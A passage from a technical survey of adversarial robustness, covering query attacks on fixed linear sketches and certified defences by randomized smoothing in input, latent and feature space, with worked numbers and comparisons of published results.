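| *Tricking the Hashing Trick* | Count-sketch or AMS; any responder | about k² | A vector that fools the standard estimator |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Any matrix; any responder | about k² | Many wrong answers, or a vector that fools the best estimator |
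| Cohen and Stemmer | Any matrix; informed responder | about k² log k | A round with nearly half the answers wrong |

Suppose a sketch has k = 10,000 numbers and must estimate lengths to within α = 0.1. Each copy needs about 100 rows, so the sketch contains about 100 copies. If we ignore constants and logarithms, using a fresh copy for each query allows α²k = 100 queries, and the older noisy defences allow α⁴k² = 10,000. Cohen and Stemmer's attack succeeds after α²k² = 1,000,000 queries.

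The range between 10,000 and 1,000,000 reflects what researchers have proved so far, and the older defences may well withstand more queries than they guarantee. For example, the signed-sum attack would need about σ²k², or a million, queries against answers with noise of size 0.1. The sketch size here is also right at the threshold k = 1/α⁴ for responders with memory, so a slightly larger sketch might have a guarantee near a million queries, depending on the logarithmic factors. The signed-sum attack also requires more than 40 times k coordinates, or 400,000 here, so it does not apply to feature vectors with 10,000 coordinates and a sketch this large.

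### Retraining the model behind a fixed projection

Most of these theorems are about lengths, but a classifier usually passes the sketch to later layers trained on it. In an appendix, Cohen and Stemmer consider a model whose projection stays fixed while its designer keeps refitting the later layers to the incoming queries. When queries consist of a signal and Gaussian noise, the best linear estimate of the signal is a single number that contains all the sketch's information about the signal. A predictor ideally fitted to those queries depends on the sketch only through that number.

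This makes the attacker's task easier. The responder no longer produces misleading correlations, so the signed sum points towards the mimic and the attack needs only O(k + α²k²) queries. The number of rounds falls even more, from about α²k log(2 + α²k) to about log(2 + α²k). In the example with k = 10,000, it falls from several hundred to about five, again ignoring constants. Adding noise to the predictor's output, rounding it or clipping it does not prevent this faster attack, because the result still depends on the sketch only through the same number.

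Refitting the readout is therefore a weak defence if the projection in front of it never changes. However, this argument assumes a perfectly fitted predictor, and Cohen and Stemmer leave open how close to a perfect fit a trained network must be for the more efficient attack to work.

They suggest two remedies. The first is to limit what the answers reveal. Adding noise provably helps with this, and a responder might also use irrelevant parts of the sketch to create decoy correlations, though nobody knows how much protection that would add. The second is to replace the projection from time to time, so that directions the attacker has learned from old answers become less useful.

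### Exceptions to the quadratic limit

The limit applies to a fixed linear sketch that answers queries about arbitrary vectors. Cohen and Stemmer describe recent streaming algorithms that avoid this limit by refreshing their representation as the data change. These algorithms follow a single stream of updates, including deletions or resets, and keep information specific to that stream. They do not produce a common sketch for vectors stored on separate machines, so they could not replace the projection in a database of compressed embeddings.

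The designer can also limit how often the attacker reuses each element. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* does this for sketches that estimate the number of distinct elements in a set. The sketch stays fixed, and the quadratic limit applies to the number of queries that include each element. The total number of queries can then be much larger, provided that no element appears in too many. This result does not automatically extend to estimating lengths or inner products.

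Restricting queries to few coordinates can prevent the answers from revealing the hidden matrix A. This works for sparse vectors under a large enough count-sketch. It also works for other matrices if every query uses only a known set of at most k coordinates and every k columns of A are linearly independent. The responder can then give the query's exact length, which reveals nothing about A. Feature vectors with thousands of active coordinates rarely meet the limit of k coordinates when k is small.

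## How Gaussian noise yields a certified radius

A hidden projection uses the same matrix every time, so its answers reveal information about that matrix. A system that draws new Gaussian noise for each answer has no fixed secret for its answers to reveal. In randomised smoothing, the system also takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and can then guarantee that no perturbation below a certain length changes the prediction.

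### The theorem

Randomised smoothing starts from a base model f, which assigns a class to every input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when the input is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable g is. (Jeremy Cohen is not the Cohen who studied attacks on sketches.) Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g returns A for every input closer to x than

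R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can even be random. Anything the system does after adding the noise, such as clipping pixel values or removing some of the noise, counts as part of f, so the guarantee still holds.

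A more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses an upper bound q on the probability of every other class. It can certify an input whose top class has less than half the votes. For example, when σ = 0.5, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.26. But Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula because they found that the votes against the top class usually go to a single runner-up. In that case q is close to 1 − p and the two formulas agree.

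### Why the theorem holds

The noise is far longer than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, compared with a radius of 0.64. But the proof depends only on the noise component in the direction of the perturbation δ, which has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The noise distributions before and after a shift overlap by 92% if the shift is 0.1 and by 52% if it is 0.64. The base model therefore receives much the same noisy inputs before and after a short perturbation.

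The proof finds the base model for which this overlap helps least:

1. Fix a perturbation δ. The base model returns A on some region of inputs, and noise centred on x lands in that region with probability at least p. The prediction survives if noise centred on x + δ lands there with probability above one half.
2. Compare how likely each point z is under the two noise distributions. The ratio of the new density to the old is exp((δ·(z−x) − |δ|²/2)/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ.
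3. Apply the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. Among all regions with probability p under the old noise, the one with the lowest probability under the new noise contains the points where this ratio is smallest. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
4. Measure the distances. The boundary of that half-space lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the perturbation moves the centre of the noise towards it by |δ|. The probability of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the inverse function of Φ⁻¹. It stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

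With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves class A with at least 75% of the votes. At length 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

No proof that uses only σ and p can certify a larger radius, since the half-space is itself a possible base model. But the true radius for a particular network can be much larger. For example, if a one-dimensional model returns B on an interval centred on x and A everywhere else, and 49% of the noisy copies land in the interval, the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.025σ. Moving x in either direction puts fewer copies in the interval, however, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the local Lipschitz constant as well as the votes to try to certify a larger radius.

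For a linear model with two classes, the theorem's certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, and smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged. In the running example with σ = 0.1, the correct class gets Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the votes, and the certified radius is 0.1. A different σ would change the vote share but not the radius. Smoothing can make a model more robust only if its boundary is curved or jagged, so that a wrong class is close to x but occupies little of the space around it.

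### The looser bound from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took their proof from differential privacy, treating the image as the database and the perturbation as a changed record. If the noise makes the computation private, a short perturbation can change the probability of each class only slightly.

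Cohen and colleagues restate the argument in their own notation. Choose a number β between 0 and 1, and let γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2|δ|²)). The probability of any class at x is then at most e^β times its probability at x + δ, plus γ, and the same holds with the two inputs exchanged. In the worst case the top class loses as much as this allows and the runner-up gains as much as it allows. The prediction is therefore safe if

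p > e^(2β) q + γ(1 + e^β).

For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the best choice of β gives a radius of about 0.20, less than a third of 0.64. Even with unanimous votes, the bound never certifies more than 0.57σ, because β cannot exceed 1, while the radius in the newer theorem grows without limit as p approaches 1. The privacy argument gives a much smaller radius because it reduces the overlap of two Gaussians to two numbers, β and γ. Bai Li and colleagues used information theory to obtain a better bound, and the Neyman-Pearson proof improves moderately on theirs.

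Differential privacy remains useful when a system uses the image more than once. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) cleans a noisy image with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. Several steps use information from the original image, and a privacy budget limits how much they can use in total.

### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a large neural network, so the system estimates them. To make a prediction, it runs n noisy copies of the input through the base model and counts the votes. It then tests whether the two leading classes could plausibly be equally likely. If so, it abstains. Otherwise, it returns the leader. At an error rate of 0.001, the probability of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true choice is at most 0.1%. At that rate, if 100 votes are split between two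 classes, the leader needs at least 67 for the system to return it.

Certification takes more votes:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and guess that the most frequent class is A.
2. Run a much larger number of new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of A. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind.
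4. If p is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class that led the first count may have led partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overestimate p. The procedure returns an incorrect radius with probability at most the chosen error rate.

If all n votes agree, the lower bound at error rate α is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No input can get a larger certificate from that many votes, even if the base model returns the same class everywhere. The table gives radii for σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.001:

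| Number of votes | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

A thousand votes are nearly enough for an input with a 90% majority. More votes mainly help with inputs on which the base model almost never errs, and even there a million unanimous votes would raise the radius only from 1.91 to 2.17.

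### Why knowing the defence does not help the attacker

The theorem covers every perturbation shorter than R, even if the attacker knows the base model, the noise level and the certificate, and has sent any number of queries. None of this changes p, which is an average over all the noise the system could draw. The defence therefore needs no limit on queries, unlike every compressed sketch in the previous section.

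An attacker can still use EOT, as they can against fresh random matrices, to get a good estimate of how to attack the smoothed classifier, but the certificate rules out success within radius R. Cohen and colleagues used such an attack on an ImageNet classifier to measure how tight their bound was in practice.

A deployed system may receive only the perturbed input x′ and never the original x, but it can still certify a radius R around x′. Then g gives the same class to every input within R of x′, including x if the perturbation was shorter than R.

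This protection requires that the attacker cannot predict the noise. If a system reused the same 100 noise vectors, or generated them from a seed the attacker could guess, its vote would be a fixed function of the input. An attacker could then search for a perturbation that fools most of those 100 noisy copies but would fool few copies made with new noise. The theorem would still hold for g, but the vote would no longer be a reliable estimate of g at the inputs the attacker chose.

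The system also needs enough votes when it makes a prediction, because with too few, an attacker can force it to abstain. For an input with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.6 is just inside the certified radius. In the worst case, it leaves the correct class with 53% of the votes. A system that uses 100 votes and needs 67 of them would then abstain more than 99% of the time, while one that uses 10,000 votes would nearly always answer. Where forced abstention is a concern, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

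### Base models that tolerate noise

A certificate is useful only if the base model classifies noisy inputs correctly, and ordinary networks do not. In high dimensions, almost every noisy copy lies far from the original image and looks unlike anything in the training data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. The smoothed classifier was correct on 63.4% of test images when its base model had trained on noisy images, but on 8.4%, slightly worse than guessing, when the base model had trained only on clean ones.

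Training on noisy images barely protected Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, but that network made each prediction from a single clean copy of the input. In smoothing, the protection comes from the vote over many noisy copies, and training on noise only makes the votes accurate. Cohen and colleagues found that the training noise should match the noise at prediction time, and that too little training noise does more harm than too much.

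Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so some designers put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and treat the two together as the base model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a version that uses a diffusion model. The system finds the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, then removes all the noise in one pass. Denoising step by step would multiply the computation for every vote by the number of steps.

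Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, adapted the classifier itself. They trained a small number of added parameters on noisy images and left the original weights unchanged. Their method trains about a thousandth as many parameters as a diffusion denoiser and performs comparably on ImageNet. The abstract reports certified accuracies of 98% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet but gives no radius, so readers cannot tell from these figures how large a perturbation the models withstand.

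### The loss of accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least r. When Cohen and colleagues published these ImageNet results in 2019, no other certified defence had proved feasible on the full-sized images:

| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
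| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change a single value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. Both changes are small for an image with 150,528 values.

More noise increases the largest certifiable radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0 reduced ordinary accuracy from 83% to 47%. However, because of the sampling ceiling, σ = 0.12 cannot certify a radius of 0.5 with 100,000 votes.

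One response is to choose a different noise level for each input. But a perturbation could then change the noise level, and with it the distribution of votes, in a way the theorem does not cover. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region, and reports good results at both small and large radii.

### The cost of sampling and ways to reduce it

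In 2019, a certificate from 100,000 votes took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 processor-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Prediction with 100 votes was much faster, taking Cohen and colleagues' system 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The system classified 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%, mostly images it would have misclassified anyway.

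Lin and colleagues compare several newer methods at σ = 0.5. Betting CS, which Voracek proposed in 2024, uses more efficient confidence bounds and needs fewer votes. An ensemble method by Horváth and colleagues combines several base models to make the votes more consistent. Accelerated Smoothing trains a second network to predict the vote counts. UCAN, from 2025, gives different coordinates different amounts of noise. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), Lin and colleagues' own method, replaces the votes with an approximation. The table gives their ImageNet results, with noise training for every method except LBS:

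| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
| Betting CS | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.9 |
| Ensemble | 50.1% | 39.6% | 120.3 |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 48.1% | 34.8% | 6.2 |
| UCAN | 58.9% | 50.1% | 121.6 |
| LBS | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

The highest figures in this table may not be the best in the field, because the comparison leaves out diffusion denoisers. They also rest on different kinds of evidence. Betting CS still counts real votes, so it is five times faster without being less rigorous. UCAN's radii are harder to interpret because its noise is unequal. The guarantee is weakest in the directions that receive the least noise, and those directions limit any single ℓ2 radius that holds in every direction.

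Accelerated Smoothing has no formal guarantee, and producing the training examples for its second network takes more than 180 hours. *RRISE* uses a similar network but adds conformal calibration, which compares the network's predictions with known results on a calibration set and corrects for the errors. In its usual form, conformal calibration limits how often predictions are wrong on new inputs that resemble the calibration set. It does not guarantee that the prediction is right for every input, so an attacker may look for inputs on which the network overestimates the radius.

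LBS avoids most of the computation by running the base model only once per input. It treats the network's features as a linear function of the noise near x and derives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores. It then converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. LBS draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is fast, and counts how often class A has the highest probability. It applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to that count and puts the result into the formula for R. The speedup is especially large on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 seconds.

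However, the confidence bound in LBS applies to samples from the approximation, whereas the theorem requires a bound on the base model's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the class scores vary little. They do not bound the error from treating the network as linear. This error can be large because the noise is large relative to the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, half the maximum length of such an image.

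Their own results suggest that the error matters. Without noise training, sampling real votes certified the correct class for only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, while LBS certified it for 85.4%. So for at least 77% of the images, LBS certified a class that sampling did not confirm, even with no perturbation. Its radii may still be useful estimates of robustness, but they do not certify the smoothed classifier in the sense of the 2019 theorem.

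### The weakness against changes to every pixel

The certified radius is an ℓ2 length. For an input of d numbers, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, this is about 2.9/255. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers, it is about 0.4/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who changes every value by one level leaves the certified region.

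R would have to be 12.2 to cover ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on the larger image. With 100,000 votes, σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and little of the image would be recognisable.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can take twice the noise with the same vote shares, which doubles the certified radius. But the larger image also has four times as many pixel values, which doubles the ℓ2 length of a given ℓ∞ change. Under this argument, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays at 2.9/255 as the image grows. Recognising 1,000 kinds of object may also depend on fine detail that averaging destroys, so a real classifier may tolerate less noise than the argument allows.

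Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. In 2020, three groups proved limits on smoothing against ℓ∞ changes in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues showed that, for any noise distribution, vote shares alone cannot give useful certificates for ℓ∞ changes much larger than 1/√d. Blum and colleagues showed that the noise needed to certify a fixed ℓ∞ change grows in proportion to √d in nearly every pixel. Kumar and colleagues found that, for noise drawn independently for each pixel, the largest ℓ∞ change that can be certified also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

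These limits apply to methods that use only the base model's votes. Protecting against ℓ∞ changes requires using more information about the model or adding noise to fewer dimensions, for example after an encoder.

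## Moving the noise and the guarantee into feature space

Two designs with confusingly similar names apply smoothing to learned features. Latent-space smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the feature vector and certifies that the predicted class stays the same within a radius around that vector. Feature-Space Smoothing adds the noise to the input and certifies that the features change little within a radius around that input.

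### Noise added to the features

Latent-space smoothing splits the model into an encoder, which turns the input into a feature vector, and a head, which turns the feature vector into a class. The system runs the encoder once, adds Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the feature vector, classifies each copy with the head and returns the most common class. The smoothing theorem then applies with the head as the base model. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies receive the same class, the certified radius is 0.64, but this radius applies to changes to the features rather than to the input.

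An encoder with Lipschitz constant L can stretch an input change by a factor of up to L, so the certified radius at the input is the feature-space radius divided by L. With L = 20, a feature-space radius of 0.64 becomes an input radius of 0.032.

The certificate needs a proven upper bound on L. Finding L exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so designers usually bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. The product is often far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same input change as much as it can. Ten layers with a bound of 1.5 each give an overall bound of about 58. An estimate below the true value is worse, because it makes the certificate false. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, warn that designers often run the power method, an iterative way to estimate a layer's bound,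 for only a few steps, which gives a value that is too small.

Shrinking the features does not increase the input radius. If the designer halves every feature, L halves, but so does the distance between the classes. The noise must then also halve to keep the same vote shares, which halves the feature-space radius. Since L has halved too, the input radius stays the same.

### Encoders that cannot stretch distances

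Zeng and colleagues avoid the estimate by building an encoder whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its convolutional layers are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. The Cayley transform is one way to guarantee orthogonality. It turns any matrix B whose transpose is −B into the orthogonal matrix Q = (I − B)(I + B)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so training can use any such B. The experiments use a different construction that also guarantees orthogonality.

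The rest of the encoder has to stay within the same limit. Zeng and colleagues use GroupSort as the nonlinear function, which sorts the numbers within small groups and never increases the distance between two vectors. Ordinary residual networks add a block's input to its output, which can double a distance, so the orthogonal version takes a weighted average of the two instead.

Zeng and colleagues compared this design with ordinary input smoothing. They made about half of each network orthogonal, using a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet34 for ImageNet:

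| Data and noise level σ | Average radius: input noise | Average radius: feature noise | Accuracy: input noise | Accuracy: feature noise | Seconds per image: input noise | Seconds per image: feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 80.8% | 77.6% | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.533 | 68.2% | 66.7% | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 13.0 | 8.0 |
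| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.654 | 0.532 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 99.8 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.166 | 1.063 | 71.9% | 68.5% | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 2.123 | 1.854 | 69.2% | 65.1% | 87.9 | 46.9 |

Adding the noise to the features cut certification time by 30% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and by about half on ImageNet. The average radius fell by 2% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and by 9% to 19% on ImageNet. The ImageNet accuracies are surprisingly high for both methods. At σ = 1.0, the input-smoothing baseline here had an accuracy of 69%, compared with 44% for Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's smoothed classifier. The difference between feature smoothing and input smoothing is therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

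The time saving comes from running the encoder once per image instead of once per vote. It does not come from compression, because the feature vector in the CIFAR-10 experiment has more than ten times as many values as the image. A larger encoder saves more time but makes the network less accurate. With 13 of 18 units orthogonal, certification took about 6 seconds, but accuracy without noise fell from 93.2% to 79.4%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and that the limit on L restricts what the encoder can learn.

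### When a feature-space radius is enough

If the attacker edits the feature vector directly, for example in a database of stored embeddings, the feature-space radius applies without division by L. The system must add the noise after the attacker's edit, because the theorem compares noise centred on the original vector with noise centred on the altered one. Noise added once, before the vector is stored, does not give this protection.

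A radius of 0.64 is almost half the distance between two perpendicular embeddings of length 1, but it is negligible for features of length 100.

A feature-space radius can also be sufficient when the designer defines the attack in a latent space, a space of internal numbers from which a model generates images. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs of original and altered images, such as the same scene under different lighting. The permitted perturbations of an image x are all the images the generator can produce from x and a latent vector of length at most ε. A certificate of radius ε for the latent vector therefore covers every permitted perturbation by definition. It does not cover real lighting changes that the generator cannot reproduce, so they also measure how closely the learned set matches real altered images.

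Text raises a similar problem. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify robustness only to changes in images, but mention that a system could handle changes to a text prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the prompt's embedding. However, an attacker who can edit only the words moves the embedding in discrete jumps, and the certificate covers a replaced word only if the resulting jump is shorter than the certified radius.

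### Noise on the input and a guarantee about the features

In *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes the input and the system adds noise to it. The base encoder f returns feature vectors of length 1. The smoothed encoder averages f over many noisy copies of the input.

The guarantee depends on the encoder's Gaussian robustness score S, which measures how well features survive noise. To calculate it, take the cosine between the features of the clean image x and those of a noisy copy, average over the noise, add 1 and divide by 2. The score is 1 if noise never changes the features, and 0.5 if the average cosine is zero. For every perturbed input x′ within distance r of x,

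cosine between the smoothed features of x′ and the unsmoothed features of x ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

provided that r is less than σΦ⁻¹(S).

Suppose S = 0.95, so the average cosine between clean and noisy features is 0.90. At r = σ, the bound is 2Φ(1.645 − 1) − 1, or about 0.48. At r = 0.5σ it is 0.75, and beyond r = 1.64σ there is no guarantee.

The proof reuses the argument behind the smoothing theorem:

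1. Keep the clean features f(x) fixed, and give every possible input z the number (1 + f(z)·f(x))/2, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. The average of this number over noisy copies of x is S. The half-space argument works for averages of such numbers as well as for vote shares, so the average over noisy copies of x′ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ).
3. Double that average and subtract 1 to obtain the inner product of the smoothed features of x′ with f(x).
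4. The smoothed features have length at most 1, because they are an average of vectors of length 1. Dividing a positive inner product by that length cannot make it smaller, so the cosine is at least as large.

The bound therefore compares a smoothed vector with an unsmoothed one. Smoothing alone may move the features of the clean image, so the bound is only 0.90 for S = 0.95 even with no perturbation.

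It also limits what a deployed system can learn from an input that may already be under attack. An ordinary smoothing certificate around the received input x′ protects the unknown original x. But the new bound, applied around x′, compares the smoothed features of x with the unsmoothed features of x′, neither of which the system uses. The bound therefore describes robustness on clean test images, but the system cannot use it to check a suspicious input.

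### Results for vision-language encoders

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders that place images and captions in a common feature space: CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They left the encoders unchanged but added the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it. They estimated S from 10,000 noisy copies of each of 2,500 ImageNet images from 50 classes.

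They counted an image as protected if the cosine stayed above 0.5. The attacks in their tests tried to minimise the cosine between the attacked and the clean features. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within a permitted distance. The other was APGD, a stronger version that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5:

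| Encoder | Average certified radius without the booster | With the booster | Certified at radius 0.5 | Protected against PGD of length 4 | Protected against APGD of length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 97.8% | 45.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 8.4% | 5.0% |

Without the booster, ordinary encoders tolerate too little noise for a useful certificate. The booster helps greatly, but even with it, no encoder had more than 2.3% of images certified at radius 0.75.

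The attacks had full access to the encoder, the denoiser and the correction network. Xia and colleagues do not report that the attacks averaged their gradients over the noise, as expectation over transformation (EOT) would. The last two columns may therefore overstate the protection. The figures also depend heavily on the attack. At length 8, for example, 79.8% of CLIP's images withstood PGD but only 5.4% withstood APGD.

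The certified figures depend on the estimate of S but not on any attack. Xia and colleagues calculate the radius from a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing, but from the estimated score itself for their own method. For example, with an estimated S of 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the cosine stays above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.49. A simple confidence bound with an error rate of 0.1%, based only on the range of the samples, would lower S to 0.93 and the radius to 0.41.

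### From stable features to stable answers

A cosine above 0.5 does not guarantee an unchanged answer. Xia and colleagues work out how high the cosine must be when the system compares an image with several candidate captions and returns the closest. Let a be the cosine between the clean image features and the best caption, b the cosine with a competing caption, and ρ the cosine between the two captions. The competitor cannot overtake the best caption as long as the cosine between the attacked and the clean features stays above

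√(1 − (a − b)²/(2(1 − ρ))).

If a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.6, this threshold is 0.998. A certificate would require S to exceed 0.9992, so noise would have to leave the features almost unchanged. But if a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the threshold is 0.82. With S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 0.14.

The experiments show the same contrast. On the 50 ImageNet classes, boosted SigLIP 2 with a head trained for the task had 81.3% of images correct and certified at radius 0.5, compared with 80.9% for ordinary smoothing with the same encoder and booster. When SigLIP 2 instead retrieved captions from COCO, where many captions were similar, its accuracy was 67.7% without noise, but at most 29.2% of images were correct and certified at radius 0.25 across the three noise levels tested.

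Xia and colleagues also protected the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that answers questions about images. Their strongest attack, FOA, could change every pixel value by up to 16/255 and reduced LLaVA's classification accuracy from 92.4% to 3.8%. With smoothing and the booster, accuracy under attack was 87.2%. The system averaged only eight noisy copies. In a captioning test, this raised the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

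No certificate covers this result, because a change of 16/255 to each of 150,528 pixel values has an ℓ2 length of 24, about fifty times the average certified radii in the table. Averaging eight noisy copies without the booster raised accuracy under attack to 70.4%, so part of the improvement may occur because the attack does not account for noise. An attack using EOT would test this explanation.

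The guarantee also covers only the features, not the text that LLaVA generates from them. Seferis and colleagues certify the generated text by adding noise to the image, having a second model label each answer harmful or harmless, and taking a vote on the labels. Their method covers the whole system, but the language model must generate a complete answer for every vote.

### Guarantees that compare two smoothed outputs

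Two earlier methods also add noise to the input and limit the change in the output, but they compare the smoothed outputs for the clean and attacked inputs.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) uses the same average of unit-length embeddings as Feature-Space Smoothing and proves that this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, in any number of dimensions. An input change of length r therefore moves the smoothed embedding by at most 0.80r/σ. In the example with S = 0.95 and r = σ, the smoothed embedding of the clean image has a length of at least 0.90 and moves by at most 0.80, so its cosine with the smoothed embedding of the attacked image is at least 0.46. This is close to the 0.48 from Feature-Space Smoothing, but it applies to two vectors that the system actually produces.

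Pautov and colleagues apply the result to few-shot learning, in which a model has only a few examples of each class. The system averages the embeddings of those examples to obtain a prototype for each class and assigns a new image to the nearest prototype. If the smoothed embedding lies at distance D₁ from the nearest prototype and D₂ from the next, and the two prototypes are a distance D apart, then its distance to the boundary between them is

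(D₂² − D₁²)/(2D).

The certified radius is the smallest such distance divided by the Lipschitz constant. With D₁ = 0.5, D₂ = 1.0, D = 1.2 and σ = 1, the distance to the boundary is 0.31 and the radius is 0.39. The paper's formula uses D² instead of D, which overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

The mean of a finite sample of noisy embeddings differs randomly from the true mean, which makes its squared distance to a prototype too large on average. Pautov and colleagues therefore calculate two means from separate noisy copies, subtract the prototype from each and take the inner product of the results. The expected value of this product is the true squared distance. For 1.2% to 3.8% of images in tests on three datasets, the system could not identify the nearest prototype with enough confidence.

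*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) covers outputs that cannot sensibly be averaged, such as the box a face detector draws around a face. The method needs only a way to measure the distance between outputs. It runs the model on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

The guarantee uses a ball of radius R around the clean output that is large enough to hold more than half of the noisy outputs after any permitted perturbation. The attacked output is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of those noisy outputs, so this second ball has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share a point, so the clean and attacked outputs are at most 2R apart. Finding the smallest ball exactly is hard for many distance measures, so the practical method uses an approximation, which raises the bound to 3R.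 For the guarantee to cover perturbations of length σ, the ball of radius R must hold about 87% of the noisy outputs for the clean image, including the margin for sampling error that Kumar and Goldstein use.

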